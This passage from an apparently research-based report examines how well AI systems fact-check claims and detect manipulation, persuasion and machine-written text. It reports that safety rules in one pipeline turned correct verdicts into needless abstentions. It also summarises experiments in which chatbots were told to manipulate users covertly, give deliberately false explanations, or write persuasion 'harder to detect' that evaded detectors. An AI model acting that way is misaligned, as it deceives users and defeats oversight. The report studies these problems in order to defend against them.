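4. It judges whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient.
5. It writes an explanation and cites its sources.

A fact-checking system given the lie about the polling station would extract the claim that the station has closed, find the official opening hours and report that the claim is probably false. It could not rule out an unexpected closure, such as one caused by a flood ten minutes earlier.

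Errors can enter at the first step, because a sentence taken out of context may mean something else. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a claim about a man's comments that omits that he made them in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. The evidence then bears differently on the extracted claim than on the original sentence. The paper sensibly proposes that missing context matters to a fact-checker only if restoring it would change the verdict. It is uncertain whether splitting text into claims helps at all. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, splitting can improve accuracy but also adds noise that sometimes makes the later steps harder.

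It can be hard to tell whether a claim is checkable without knowing what it refers to. For example, "Project Lantern cut burglaries by a fifth" is checkable if Project Lantern is a police scheme, but not if it is the plot of a television series. *ContextClaim* (2026) therefore proposes looking up the people and things a claim mentions before deciding whether the claim is checkable.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated failures of search from failures of judgement. They ran 293 claims from three standard test sets through a pipeline built on an open model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At first the pipeline searched only small stores of passages that human annotators had selected as relevant. When the researchers switched it to the full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy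 fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Letting the model plan extra searches took more computation and did not recover the loss.

Searching for evidence can also mislead a detector, because someone who can publish a false claim can publish false evidence for it. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), the model Qwen-turbo rejected 98% of false claims in the hardest group, but as few as 52% after the researchers showed it fabricated evidence.

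A fact-checking system can have complete evidence for a claim and still give the wrong verdict. In the easy condition, Pavlíček and colleagues' pipeline gave the model complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. But the pipeline answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and the evidence was complete for 33 of these. The model itself abstained on 15 of the 33, and the pipeline's safety rules overturned its verdict on the other 18.

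In one of these failures, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The pipeline found a sentence that contradicted the claim, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it then gave the verdict "supported". A rule that requires a supporting passage for every "supported" verdict changed the answer to "not enough information".

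These rules are meant to make the system abstain when it cannot point to its evidence. They lowered accuracy on the real-world claims in the test by six points, to 65%. A program that answered "refuted" every time would have scored 66%, because two-thirds of those claims were false. When the researchers repeated a run with identical inputs, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed. Ten models of up to 122 billion parameters also abstained and had verdicts overturned when given identical evidence, so the problem is not limited to one model, though none of the ten was a frontier system.

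*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) categorized the mistakes of an even smaller model. The model accepted claims because they shared words with the document, missed negations, failed to combine facts from several sentences, and sometimes invented a justification. Some claims can be checked more strictly. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which looks up financial figures in official filings and uses a logic program for the arithmetic. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other systems accepted between 6 and 92.

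The explanation can introduce new falsehoods even when the verdict is right. On an October 2026 leaderboard that *GauntletScore* (2026) cites, the latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, hallucinated at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. The models were given a source document but added claims that it did not support.

Errors also accumulate over a long text. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. If a fact-checker judged each claim correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 37 right in only about 15% of conversations. If every claim were true, it would wrongly dispute about two per conversation, on average.

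### Accuracy on AI-written misinformation

How well AI detects AI-written fake news depends heavily on how the articles were made. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) tested models on articles that AI had written using different strategies. The table gives the share of fake articles that each model labelled as fake.

| Strategy for writing the fake | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning |
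|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly for fake news | 10% | 73% | 82% | 92% |
| Expand a false statement | 29% | 87% | 92% | 95% |
| Slightly misrepresent a fact | 2% | 49% | 55% | 66% |
| Mismatch the facts | 2% | 50% | 58% | 66% |
| Fabricate the context | 2% | 60% | 67% | 78% |
| Imitate a style | 12% | 62% | 67% | 75% |

Models improved greatly in about a year. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o missed nearly all the fakes. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since this test, and they probably do better still. But articles with one altered fact will probably remain harder to detect than entirely invented ones, because they contain fewer things that could look wrong. The best model in the table still missed a third of the fakes made by slightly misrepresenting a fact.

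The table gives only detection rates, so it doesn't show how many honest articles would be flagged to readers. A model that called every article fake would score 100% in every row.

Commercial chatbots do well on straightforward questions about recent news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six of them on 150 questions a day for 14 days. They answered 88% correctly on average, and the best reached about 95%. These were favourable conditions, according to the study, and answering a factual question is easier than judging an article written to deceive.

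### When every sentence is true

The bike-lane article passes all five steps of the pipeline. The fact-checker extracts the claims that the council painted a bike lane on the street and that three cyclists had accidents there in the following six months. It confirms both using the council's announcement and the accident records, then correctly tells the reader that the article's factual claims are accurate. The reader now has more reason to trust the article, and so to believe that the lane made the street more dangerous.

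The pipeline fails here because none of the claims states the false belief. *SoK* distinguishes soundness, which depends on what a claim means, from misleadingness, which depends on what a reader infers from it. Splitting a text into claims may lose what its sentences imply together, even if the split preserves the truth of each sentence.

*Beware of deception* (2023) uses "half-truths" to mean statements that mislead by omission. One example it gives is a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a 2023 census. The claim left out that the government would provide them.

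One remedy is for the fact-checker to work out what an ordinary reader would conclude from the article, then check that conclusion as an additional claim. For the bike-lane article, the extra claim is "the lane made the street more dangerous", and checking it requires accident figures from before the lane was built. Results from *RCMN* (2026), a benchmark of misleading public messages, suggest that models can often do the first step, inferring the likely reader interpretation from a claim and some context. They were much less reliable at identifying how a message misled people, particularly when that depended on omitted information.

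Another remedy is to compare the article with other accounts of the same events. In *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), a language model compares segments of an article with segments of other reports, and infers whether the article has left something out and why. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) has the model write out the missing fact, which here would be something like "nine cyclists had accidents on this street in the six months before".

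The missing fact is more useful to a reader than a guess about the motive, which can't be determined from the text alone. Comparing accounts won't reveal the missing figures if every local outlet copied the same press release, because all the accounts would lack them.

AI judges are poor at detecting omissions, even when they have a complete record to compare the text against. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested them on medical notes from which researchers had removed facts. One of several scoring methods looked promising in a first trial, where it caught 47% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of complete notes. On 131 new notes with omissions, it caught only 23%, and its false positive rate rose to 8.5%. Omissions in news are harder to detect because no complete record of an event exists.

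Even if a fact-checker found the earlier figures, a drop from nine accidents to three would not prove that the lane made the street safer. If the lane had no effect and each of the 12 accidents was equally likely to happen before or after it, there would still be about a 7% chance of three or fewer happening afterwards. The safest correction is to give the reader the earlier figure and say that the article left it out.

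### What AI fact-checks do to readers

Readers could use help telling whether AI-written text is false. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) reports that a review of 24 randomized trials found that people now often rate false AI-written text as more believable than true information.

In an early experiment, DeVerna and colleagues found that fact-checks by a large language model can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2024). According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses part of the data, the researchers recruited 2,159 Americans and used 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 with each headline, and others saw none.

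The AI correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones. It called 20% of the true headlines false and was unsure about the other 65%. Its overall accuracy was about 52%, barely more than it would have got by calling everything false. Measuring only how many false headlines a tool catches can therefore mislead the people who build it. Because this AI was so inaccurate, we can learn little from the experiment about how readers respond to a good fact-checker.

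*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI corrected people's beliefs about news items but did not give them a lasting ability to tell real news from fake. In one exchange, a participant was fairly sure that a real report about elections in Kyrgyzstan was fake, but became completely confident that it was real after the AI explained the country's political situation and election procedures. Such conversations are useful protection only when the AI is available and correct.

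In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an AI system's verdict on a statement is wrong. They asked 589 Americans to rate how true each of a series of statements was, from 1 to 5. Participants could revise each rating after seeing the AI system's verdict, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. Half the design used bare verdicts ("This is false"), and the other half added a reason written by GPT-3 ("This is false because...").

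For news headlines, the estimated effects of a wrong verdict were large:

| AI feedback | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change when the AI gave a false explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Wrong verdicts lowered belief in true headlines more than they raised belief in false ones. A dishonest fact-checker could therefore do most of its harm by casting doubt on accurate reporting.

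The explanations made the fact-checker's mistakes more convincing. This is a problem for anyone designing such a system, because explanations are supposed to let readers catch its mistakes. In an unplanned analysis, false explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were somewhat more likely to believe a false one after a false explanation. Participants believed false headlines less, by about a third of a point, when the explanation did not logically support the verdict.

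Danry and colleagues selected the explanations for quality, so a model's ordinary errors might be less convincing. But GPT-3 is a very old model, and current models write much better arguments. Neither ChatGPT 3.5 nor GPT-3 searched for evidence or gave readers links in these experiments. A fact-checker's mistakes might be easier to spot if it cites real sources and readers follow the links.

Greater accuracy makes such errors rarer but could make each one more harmful. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* points out that a system that is 95% accurate encourages a degree of reliance that a 70% accurate one does not.

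### AI-written Community Notes

The social network X already uses AI fact-checking at scale. In its Community Notes program, volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems can write notes too, but only humans rate them, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed.

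Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the most prolific AI writer, which X's own team runs. It works roughly like this:

1. It receives posts that users have asked for a note on or otherwise questioned.
2. A model predicts which of these posts are likely to get a note that raters find helpful.
3. Two versions of the Grok language model research the post and draft notes, or decline if the post needs none or they cannot find good sources.
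4. Other models reject weak drafts. One compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited sources.
5. After submission, the system watches the ratings and deletes notes that are likely to fail.

In June 2026 this writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed to everyone, though its notes received only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. Among posts with a note on display, 42% had no human-written proposal and 30% had no AI-written one, so humans and AI mostly covered different posts. By September, X was showing 86% more notes a day than before AI writers joined.

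Miller and colleagues work for the company that runs the system, but outsiders have also found that the AI notes do well. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X showed 18.0% of the AI-written notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and 8.9% of the human-written ones. This comparison favors the AI writers because they only get posts that users have already questioned, while humans can write about any post.

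Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison. They ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes. But people usually wrote first, so the human notes collected more ratings, and X's algorithm marks down notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). Politically moderate raters were about ten percentage points more favourable to the AI notes, but this advantage shrank towards both political extremes.

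AI note writers also seem to look for omissions that claim-by-claim checking misses. R Street found that they marked 80% of the posts they wrote about as "missing important context", compared with 60% for human writers. A note giving the earlier accident figures would be a good response to the bike-lane article. But the AI writers apply this label themselves, so it doesn't show that the missing context mattered, and raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary.

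The human raters are a real safeguard, but they judge whether a note is helpful, not directly whether it is true. X has trained one of its two note-writing models on what people found helpful in the past. This training should make the model better at writing accurate, well-sourced notes, but it could also make it better at writing notes that only seem accurate and well-sourced. Danry and colleagues' results suggest that raters would not always notice the difference. Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree protects against partisan notes, but protects less against errors that sound plausible to both sides.

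A few accounts also now write a much larger share of the notes on X. In an early count reported by Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes on display each day. By May 2026, according to Indicator, eight accounts were writing 50.3% of them. If one of the main AI writers repeatedly misses a certain kind of error, that could now affect a large share of the corrections on X, and other AI writers may miss it too. The AI notes also depend on human reporting, since they often cite news agencies and fact-checking sites such as Reuters, AFP and Snopes.

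Human rating also takes time. Most notes never get enough ratings for a decision, and R Street found that the notes that do wait a median of about six hours, whether a person or an AI wrote them. By then, a false claim on election day that a polling station had closed would usually have kept some voters away.

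## Telling whether the text manipulates its reader

A fact-checker can look up a polling station's opening hours, but no record lists which ways of influencing people are unfair. Most developers of manipulation detectors therefore start with a list of manipulation techniques and build the detector to look for them.

1. Researchers write the list and define each technique.
2. Human annotators read sample texts and mark which techniques each one uses.
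3. The developers train a classifier on these labels, or they give a language model the definitions and ask it which techniques a text uses. A model that works from definitions needs the human labels only as a test of its answers.

### Lists of techniques

One list of persuasion techniques comes from SemEval 2023 Task 3, a public contest in detecting persuasion in news. Annotators marked techniques such as loaded language and appeals to fear in each paragraph of online articles in several languages. Many researchers have since adopted the list and the articles, according to *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026). The list covers persuasion in the wide sense, so honest writers use these techniques too, as when a columnist uses loaded language by calling a famine an outrage.

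DarkBench is a list made for chatbots. Its categories are "dark patterns", a term that web designers use for tricks such as pre-ticked boxes that steer people against their own interests. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, use five of the categories in a tool that monitors a chatbot conversation and warns the user:

- sycophancy, or hollow flattery
- brand bias, or favouring a particular product
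- anthropomorphization, or claiming human feelings and memories
- sneaking, or slipping in a topic that the user never raised as if it followed naturally
- harmful generation, or giving unsafe or false advice.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) presents the PUPPET taxonomy, which lists 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. The taxonomy also includes a group of questions about whether the influence is manipulative, which cover how well it hides its aim, which weakness it exploits, and how closely it is tailored to the person. Another group concerns whether the influence is wrong, which depends on whose interests it serves, how vulnerable the person is, and whether they can undo what they were steered into. Shen and colleagues do not require every feature to be present.

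One example is a person who tells a chatbot that they feel alone. A chatbot that secretly aims to increase the person's dependence might use the fact that they are introverted and offer to be the one place they can always come to. A chatbot with a better aim might offer equally warm support but leave the person free to look elsewhere.

Some entries on these lists, such as a chatbot's claim to remember something, appear in the text itself. Others depend on what the writer or operator wants, which a detector has to infer.

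### The Manipulation Fuse

A test can easily mix these two kinds of evidence, as an early detector of AI manipulation shows. *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) proposed a "Manipulation Fuse", a classifier that checks a language model's answer before the user sees it and blocks it or adds a warning.

One study asked five language models to write hints for quiz questions, requesting 20 truthful hints and 120 that argued for a wrong answer. Annotators judged that 72 of the 120 contained false or misleading information. In many of the rest, the model had given away the right answer or admitted that the hint was false. The same five models then judged, yes or no, whether each hint contained "misleading or false information", first from the hint alone and then with the prompt that produced it.

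With the prompt, GPT-4 caught all 72 misleading hints and Mixtral, an open model, caught 93%. Their precision was only 0.66 and 0.68, respectively. GPT-4's precision implies that it flagged about 109 of the 140 hints, around 37 of them wrongly. Few of the wrongly flagged hints were truthful, because each model made at most two mistakes in 40 judgements of truthful hints. Most were failed attempts at manipulation, which people also found hard to classify. One such hint steered the player away from the right answer but opened with the words "False Hint".

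The high detection rates overstate how well these detectors would work for readers, because they were measured with the prompt visible. Many of the prompts explicitly told the model to write a false hint, and all five models detected substantially fewer misleading hints when they couldn't see the prompt. A reader's detector would almost never have access to the operator's instructions.

The Fuse also checked for falsehood rather than manipulative techniques. In practice it was a fact-checker without a search engine, although Wilczyński and colleagues point out that a statement can manipulate without being false. A psychologist who classified the hints by their main method found that 82.5% relied on logical argument and 17.5% on emotion. Manipulative hints were somewhat more emotional than truthful ones on average, but a detector that looked only for emotional pressure would have missed most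 of them.

### Open and subtle persuasion

In January 2026, Modzelewski and colleagues introduced Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 AI-written persuasive texts, to find out whether AI persuasion is harder to detect than human persuasion. They began with human-written English passages from three sources: the SemEval news articles, posts on X by diplomats and government authorities, and ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. From each source they took 500 passages that annotators had labelled persuasive and 500 labelled not persuasive.

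Four language models then produced new versions of every persuasive passage in four ways:

- Paraphrase: reword the passage and keep the same level of persuasion.
- Subtle rewriting: keep the meaning, but make the persuasion "more subtle and harder to detect".
- Intensified rewriting: keep the meaning, but make the persuasion stronger.
- Open-ended writing: write a new persuasive text from a one-sentence factual summary of the passage.

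This gave about 24,000 texts in English. The researchers made about 41,000 more in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian from news articles. Two trained annotators checked 400 of the English texts, and both accepted 88% of them as faithful to the facts, persuasive and true to the instruction.

The same four models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.0 Flash) were also the detectors. They judged whether each text was persuasive, without seeing any labelled examples. The table gives their F1 scores on the texts based on English news, and the average change across all three English sources.

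| Version | GPT-4.1 Mini | Llama 3.3 | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Average change in F1, all English texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human original | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | – |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.75 | −0.67% |
| Subtle | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.65 | −20.42% |
| Intensified | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | +5.33% |
| Open-ended | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.81 | +9.75% |

AI-written persuasion was therefore easier to detect than human persuasion when the model wrote freely, and much harder when the model was asked to be subtle. The pattern was the same in the other five languages. Machine style alone seems to have made little difference, since the paraphrases, also machine-written, scored almost the same as the originals.

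A program that flagged every text would have an F1 of 0.67, because half the texts in each English test were persuasive. All four detectors scored below that on the subtle rewrites from every English source. Even on the original, human-written Reddit comments, they did no better than that, scoring between 0.62 and 0.67. Readers should not expect much from these detectors on subtle text. The scores do not prove the detectors useless, though, because a detector that flags rarely but correctly can also have a low F1.

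The detectors were probably reacting to forceful wording. An analysis of 196 linguistic features found that the intensified versions contained more comparatives and superlatives, such as "faster" and "worst", while the open-ended texts contained more commands. The subtle versions contained more plain statements and more uses of "might".

Modzelewski and colleagues did not measure whether the texts persuaded anyone. The detectors may have done worse on subtle texts because they missed persuasion that was as strong as in the originals, or because toning down the wording removed much of the persuasion, making "not persuasive" sometimes the right answer. The annotators' check supports the first explanation, but they judged whether each text followed its instruction, so they must have known what it was supposed to do. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the number of factual claims predicted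 how far opinions moved, so a rewrite that keeps the claims may lose little of its effect. Showing readers both versions and measuring their beliefs would settle which explanation is right.

Persuaficial also tests for persuasion, not manipulation. Many ChangeMyView comments are open arguments addressed to someone who asked for them. A detector with a perfect score would flag all the persuasive ones, along with the honest charity appeal. The four detectors were small or mid-sized models that are now well over a year old. Newer models have become much better at detecting machine authorship and fake news, and they may have improved at detecting persuasion too.

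### How far people agree

Two recent projects asked people to label manipulation in chatbot replies and got very different results. Both measured agreement with kappa. If *a* is the share of texts on which they agree and *c* is the share on which chance alone would make them agree, then

κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study, two researchers judged the same 150 replies, and each found a dark pattern in 47. Two people each flagging 47 replies at random would agree on about 57% of the 150. The researchers agreed on 90.7%, so κ = (0.907 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about 0.78.

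In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, before building their interface, the researchers explored whether a classifier could find an agent's tactics and hidden incentives from the conversation alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies as a standard for the classifier.

| | DISARM pilot | AI Watchdog |
|---|---|---|
| What the labels cover | PUPPET's 17 tactics and 5 hidden incentives | 5 DarkBench categories |
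| Agreement between two people | κ = 0.352 to 0.486 | κ = 0.78 |
| Language-model classifier | κ = 0.010 to 0.106 with the two people | About 80% agreement with the script |

The DISARM classifier's agreement with the researchers was close to chance, so they abandoned it. They instead used an oracle detector, which took each reply's tactic and incentive from the agent's own plan. None of the 12 people who tried an early version rejected a tag outright, but accepting a tag that an interface has already attached is much easier than finding the same tactic unaided.

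AI Watchdog's classifier did far better. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 90 replies each and chose Llama 3.3 70B, which matched the script on 92% of them. Agreement fell to about 80% in the experiment. Some decline was likely, because picking the best of nine models on a small test favours lucky ones, and real participants took the conversations in new directions.

Each participant saw 28 replies, 10 of which were scripted to contain a dark pattern. On average the classifier caught 8.7 of those 10 and raised 4.4 alerts on the other 18, for a detection rate of 87%, a false positive rate of about 25%, a precision of 66% and a kappa of about 0.59. The script is an imperfect standard because GPT-4o, which played the chatbot, did not always follow it. But the human coders found a dark pattern in only 2% of the replies meant to be neutral, so most of the extra alerts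 were probably mistakes. If only 5% of replies contained a dark pattern, about 16% of the same classifier's alerts would be correct.

The gap between the two projects probably comes mainly from how visible the manipulation was. AI Watchdog's chatbot had instructions to put each pattern into words. For anthropomorphization, it had to claim a memory or physical sensation, such as the smell of bread. For brand bias, it had to describe one hotel warmly in two or three sentences and the other in exactly one plain sentence. The annotators are unlikely to explain the gap, because in both projects they were members of the research team.

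The classifier's definitions closely matched these instructions. Its definition of brand bias mentioned "multiple sentences for one option, one sentence for the other". The classifier therefore had, in effect, a description of how the manipulation was produced, which won't be available for text written by a stranger.

DISARM's agent, by contrast, chose its own tactics and had to hide its agenda. The annotators also had many more labels, which gave them more ways to disagree. AI Watchdog's manipulative replies stood out against neutral ones, whereas an agent that pursues a hidden aim throughout may try to influence the reader slightly even in replies without a recognised tactic. The two projects used different texts, so their results don't show how much each factor contributed.

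Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, found similar disagreement with another list. Fourteen trained annotators rated 1,680 conversations between AI assistants and simulated users for 15 manipulation strategies, each from 0 to 10. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120 while others used a much narrower range, and even people who rated the same conversations had different scoring habits. After the researchers put the scores on a common scale, the AI judge's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.459. The judge's scores therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones, though the researchers call the correlation strong evidence that the judge is reliable. The judge also had two pieces of information that a reader's detector would lack: the assistant's private reasoning and the fact that the benchmark was about covert manipulation.

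### When the words are the same

An honest charity appeal and a fraudulent one can use exactly the same words and differ only in whether their claims are true and what their writers intend. A detector using the PUPPET list would mark the same emotional pressure in both, so better annotators would solve only part of the problem.

The fact-checking methods already described can sometimes test a text's claims, such as whether the charity is registered and what it does with donations. In one of AI Watchdog's brand-bias scenarios, the chatbot favoured a hotel that had lower Google ratings and a higher price than the alternative nearby. Looking up both hotels would give a detector much better evidence of bias than counting warm adjectives.

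A text's aim is harder to establish, and several of these projects relied on information outside the text to identify it. The most successful versions of the Manipulation Fuse used the operator's prompt, the CogManip judge used the assistant's reasoning, and DISARM used the agent's plan. AI Watchdog's classifier used only the conversation, but it relied on patterns that its designers had made visible.

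The aim behind a reply may become clear only over a long conversation. One recommendation of a paid app may be good advice, but if replies about sleep, loneliness and exam stress all end by recommending the same app, the user has reason to suspect that somebody profits from it. Someone reading a single leaflet, email or post can't make this comparison.

Neutral writing can be hard to tell from manipulation. One of CogManip's strategies, "strategic sandbagging", includes hiding a settled conclusion behind a neutral manner. Yue and colleagues told one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy. Its scores for encouraging dependence and for emotional blackmail fell, but its scores for sandbagging and obfuscation rose. The researchers suggest that the rise may reflect more cautious wording rather than harmful manipulation. If so, the AI judge mistook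 honest caution for manipulation.

The subtle rewrites in Persuaficial pose the opposite risk, because they used hedges and plain statements to make persuasion look like ordinary information. A detector will miss them if it treats hedging as a sign of honest writing, and will flag careful writers if it treats hedging as a sign of manipulation.

### Whether to flag techniques anyway

One argument for flagging techniques is that a system can do it accurately without judging the writer's aim. The flag "This letter asks for money by describing one child's suffering" is true of both charity letters. Readers can check that description against the text, which they can't do with a bare label of "manipulative", and then decide whether the appeal is fair.

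Some techniques are also wrong whatever the aim. A chatbot that claims to remember the smell of bread at a Paris bakery is making a false claim, even if the bakery is excellent. A countdown to the end of an offer is deceptive if the offer does not end. A detector told that a chatbot wrote the text can identify the false memory without any other information, and it can test the countdown by checking the page again the next day.

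Experiments with readers also provide some support. DISARM's accurate tags reduced how far a manipulative agent shifted beliefs, and one version of AI Watchdog's warnings made people less likely to follow steered advice, even though its classifier raised false alarms. If Akbulut and colleagues are right that manipulation can wrong a person even when it fails, a reader may want to know about failed attempts too.

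One objection to detectors of emotional techniques is that they could end up catching mostly honest people and the least competent manipulators. A single sentence of instruction made Persuaficial's texts much harder to detect, so an operator who knows about a detector can easily avoid it. An honest fundraiser, or a doctor who shows a smoker a picture of a diseased lung, may never think to tone down their message.

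A user would also see frequent false alarms, about one every six replies at the rate in the AI Watchdog experiment. If trained people agree only moderately on which tactic a reply uses, the writer of a flagged text has no clear standard for contesting the label.

Counting techniques may not identify the texts that influence people most. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the US and UK discuss an everyday question with GPT-4o, which in most conditions secretly steered them towards a harmful or a beneficial goal. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers ran prompts from four earlier manipulation and persuasion detectors on the conversations. The strategies these detectors found did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed.

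This does not prove that the techniques are harmless. The DISARM pilot suggests that a detector may label tactics almost at random, and such labels would not correlate with anything. The measure also counted movement away from the chatbot's goal as belief change. But Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that the frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which agents with only a hidden aim influenced people nearly as much as agents that also had explicit psychological strategies. If hidden aims account for most of the influence, a list of techniques directs attention to the wrong thing.

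Another approach is to predict how much a text will change its reader's beliefs, instead of looking for manipulation techniques. When Shen and colleagues asked language models to estimate how much each participant's belief had changed, the estimates correlated moderately with the real changes (about 0.3 to 0.5). Some models consistently overestimated the changes and others underestimated them. Such a tool could warn readers that a conversation is likely to change their minds, but it would also flag a sound argument from an honest adviser.

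There is better evidence for flagging a few specific faults than for scoring how manipulative a text is overall. These faults include false claims of human experience, invented deadlines and recommendations that conflict with public ratings. Emotional appeals do not belong among them unless the detector has some evidence about the facts behind the appeal. A donor who receives the charity letter would learn more from the charity's registration and accounts than from an "appeal to pity" tag.

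## Whether detectors keep pace with generators

Most detection rates given so far come from fixed sets of texts produced without any attempt to avoid detection. But generators change every few months, and some operators try to avoid detection. In March 2023 a group of computer scientists, most of them at the University of Maryland, argued that authorship detectors must eventually fail. Colleagues in the same department published a reply a month later.

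### The argument that authorship detection must fail

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) base their argument in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* on how much two sources of writing differ. They measure this by *total variation distance* (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of texts. If 30% of a chatbot's emails and 10% of people's emails contain the phrase "I hope this finds you well", the TV between the two is at least 0.2. A TV of 0 means the sources are identical, and a TV of 1 means no text could come from both.

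1. As generators improve, their text becomes more like human text, so TV shrinks.
2. Any detector flags some set of texts. By the definition of TV, its detection rate cannot exceed its false positive rate by more than TV.
3. Plotting the highest possible detection rate at every false positive rate, and taking the area under that curve, gives a ceiling: AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.
4. As TV approaches zero, therefore, every possible detector approaches guessing, including those that nobody has invented yet.

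| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) shows that if half the texts are machine-written, a detector will misclassify at least ½(1 − TV) of all the texts, even with perfect knowledge of both sources. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text. A better algorithm can reduce errors only to this minimum, which is 40% when TV is 0.2.

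The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on whether TV shrinks as generators improve. Sadasivan and colleagues call this intuitive but hard to verify, because there are too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each. They offer two small experiments as support. In one, simple neural networks learned an artificial language in which every text was three symbols long, so the researchers could calculate TV exactly. In the other, they compared human web text with text from four sizes of GPT-2, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups to make the estimate manageable. In both, larger models came closer to the text they were imitating.

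Those models had learned only to imitate text. Today's chatbots are also trained to be helpful assistants, which may move their writing away from ordinary human prose. The best recent measurements suggest that their writing is still far from human prose. TV is at least as large as the gap between a detector's detection rate and its false positive rate. In Desai and colleagues' 2026 test, Pangram caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 trustworthy human ones, so TV for those texts must be about 0.97 or more. This applies only to that mix of generators, prompts and lengths, but it is far above 0.2, and the predicted failure has not happened for ordinary chatbot text.

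A detector can fail because the two sources are close or because the detector is bad, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

A high average TV can also hide small TVs between particular writers and generators. Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human writing. A schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft write very differently, and so does one chatbot under two different prompts. A general-purpose detector has to separate even the most machine-like human writers from the most human-like generators. Schnell cites a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. The rate dropped to 11.6% after ChatGPT reworked the vocabulary, even though a machine had then helped write the essays. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, built detectors for essays from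 the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test. Those detectors were almost perfect on their test essays and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native speakers.

### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). They accept the limit on detection but point out that it applies to a detector that sees one text. A detector that sees many texts from the same source can do much better.

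For example, suppose one coin lands heads 40% of the time and another 60%, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.2. Someone who sees a single toss and guesses which coin it was will be wrong 40% of the time. After a hundred tosses of the same coin, they will be wrong only about 2% of the time.

For *n* independent texts, a standard inequality guarantees that the distance between the two sources is at least

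1 − (1 − TV²)^(*n*/2).

With TV = 0.2 and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 0.87. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a looser bound, which gives 0.73. At a distance of 0.87, the best detector's false positive rate and miss rate add up to at most 13%.

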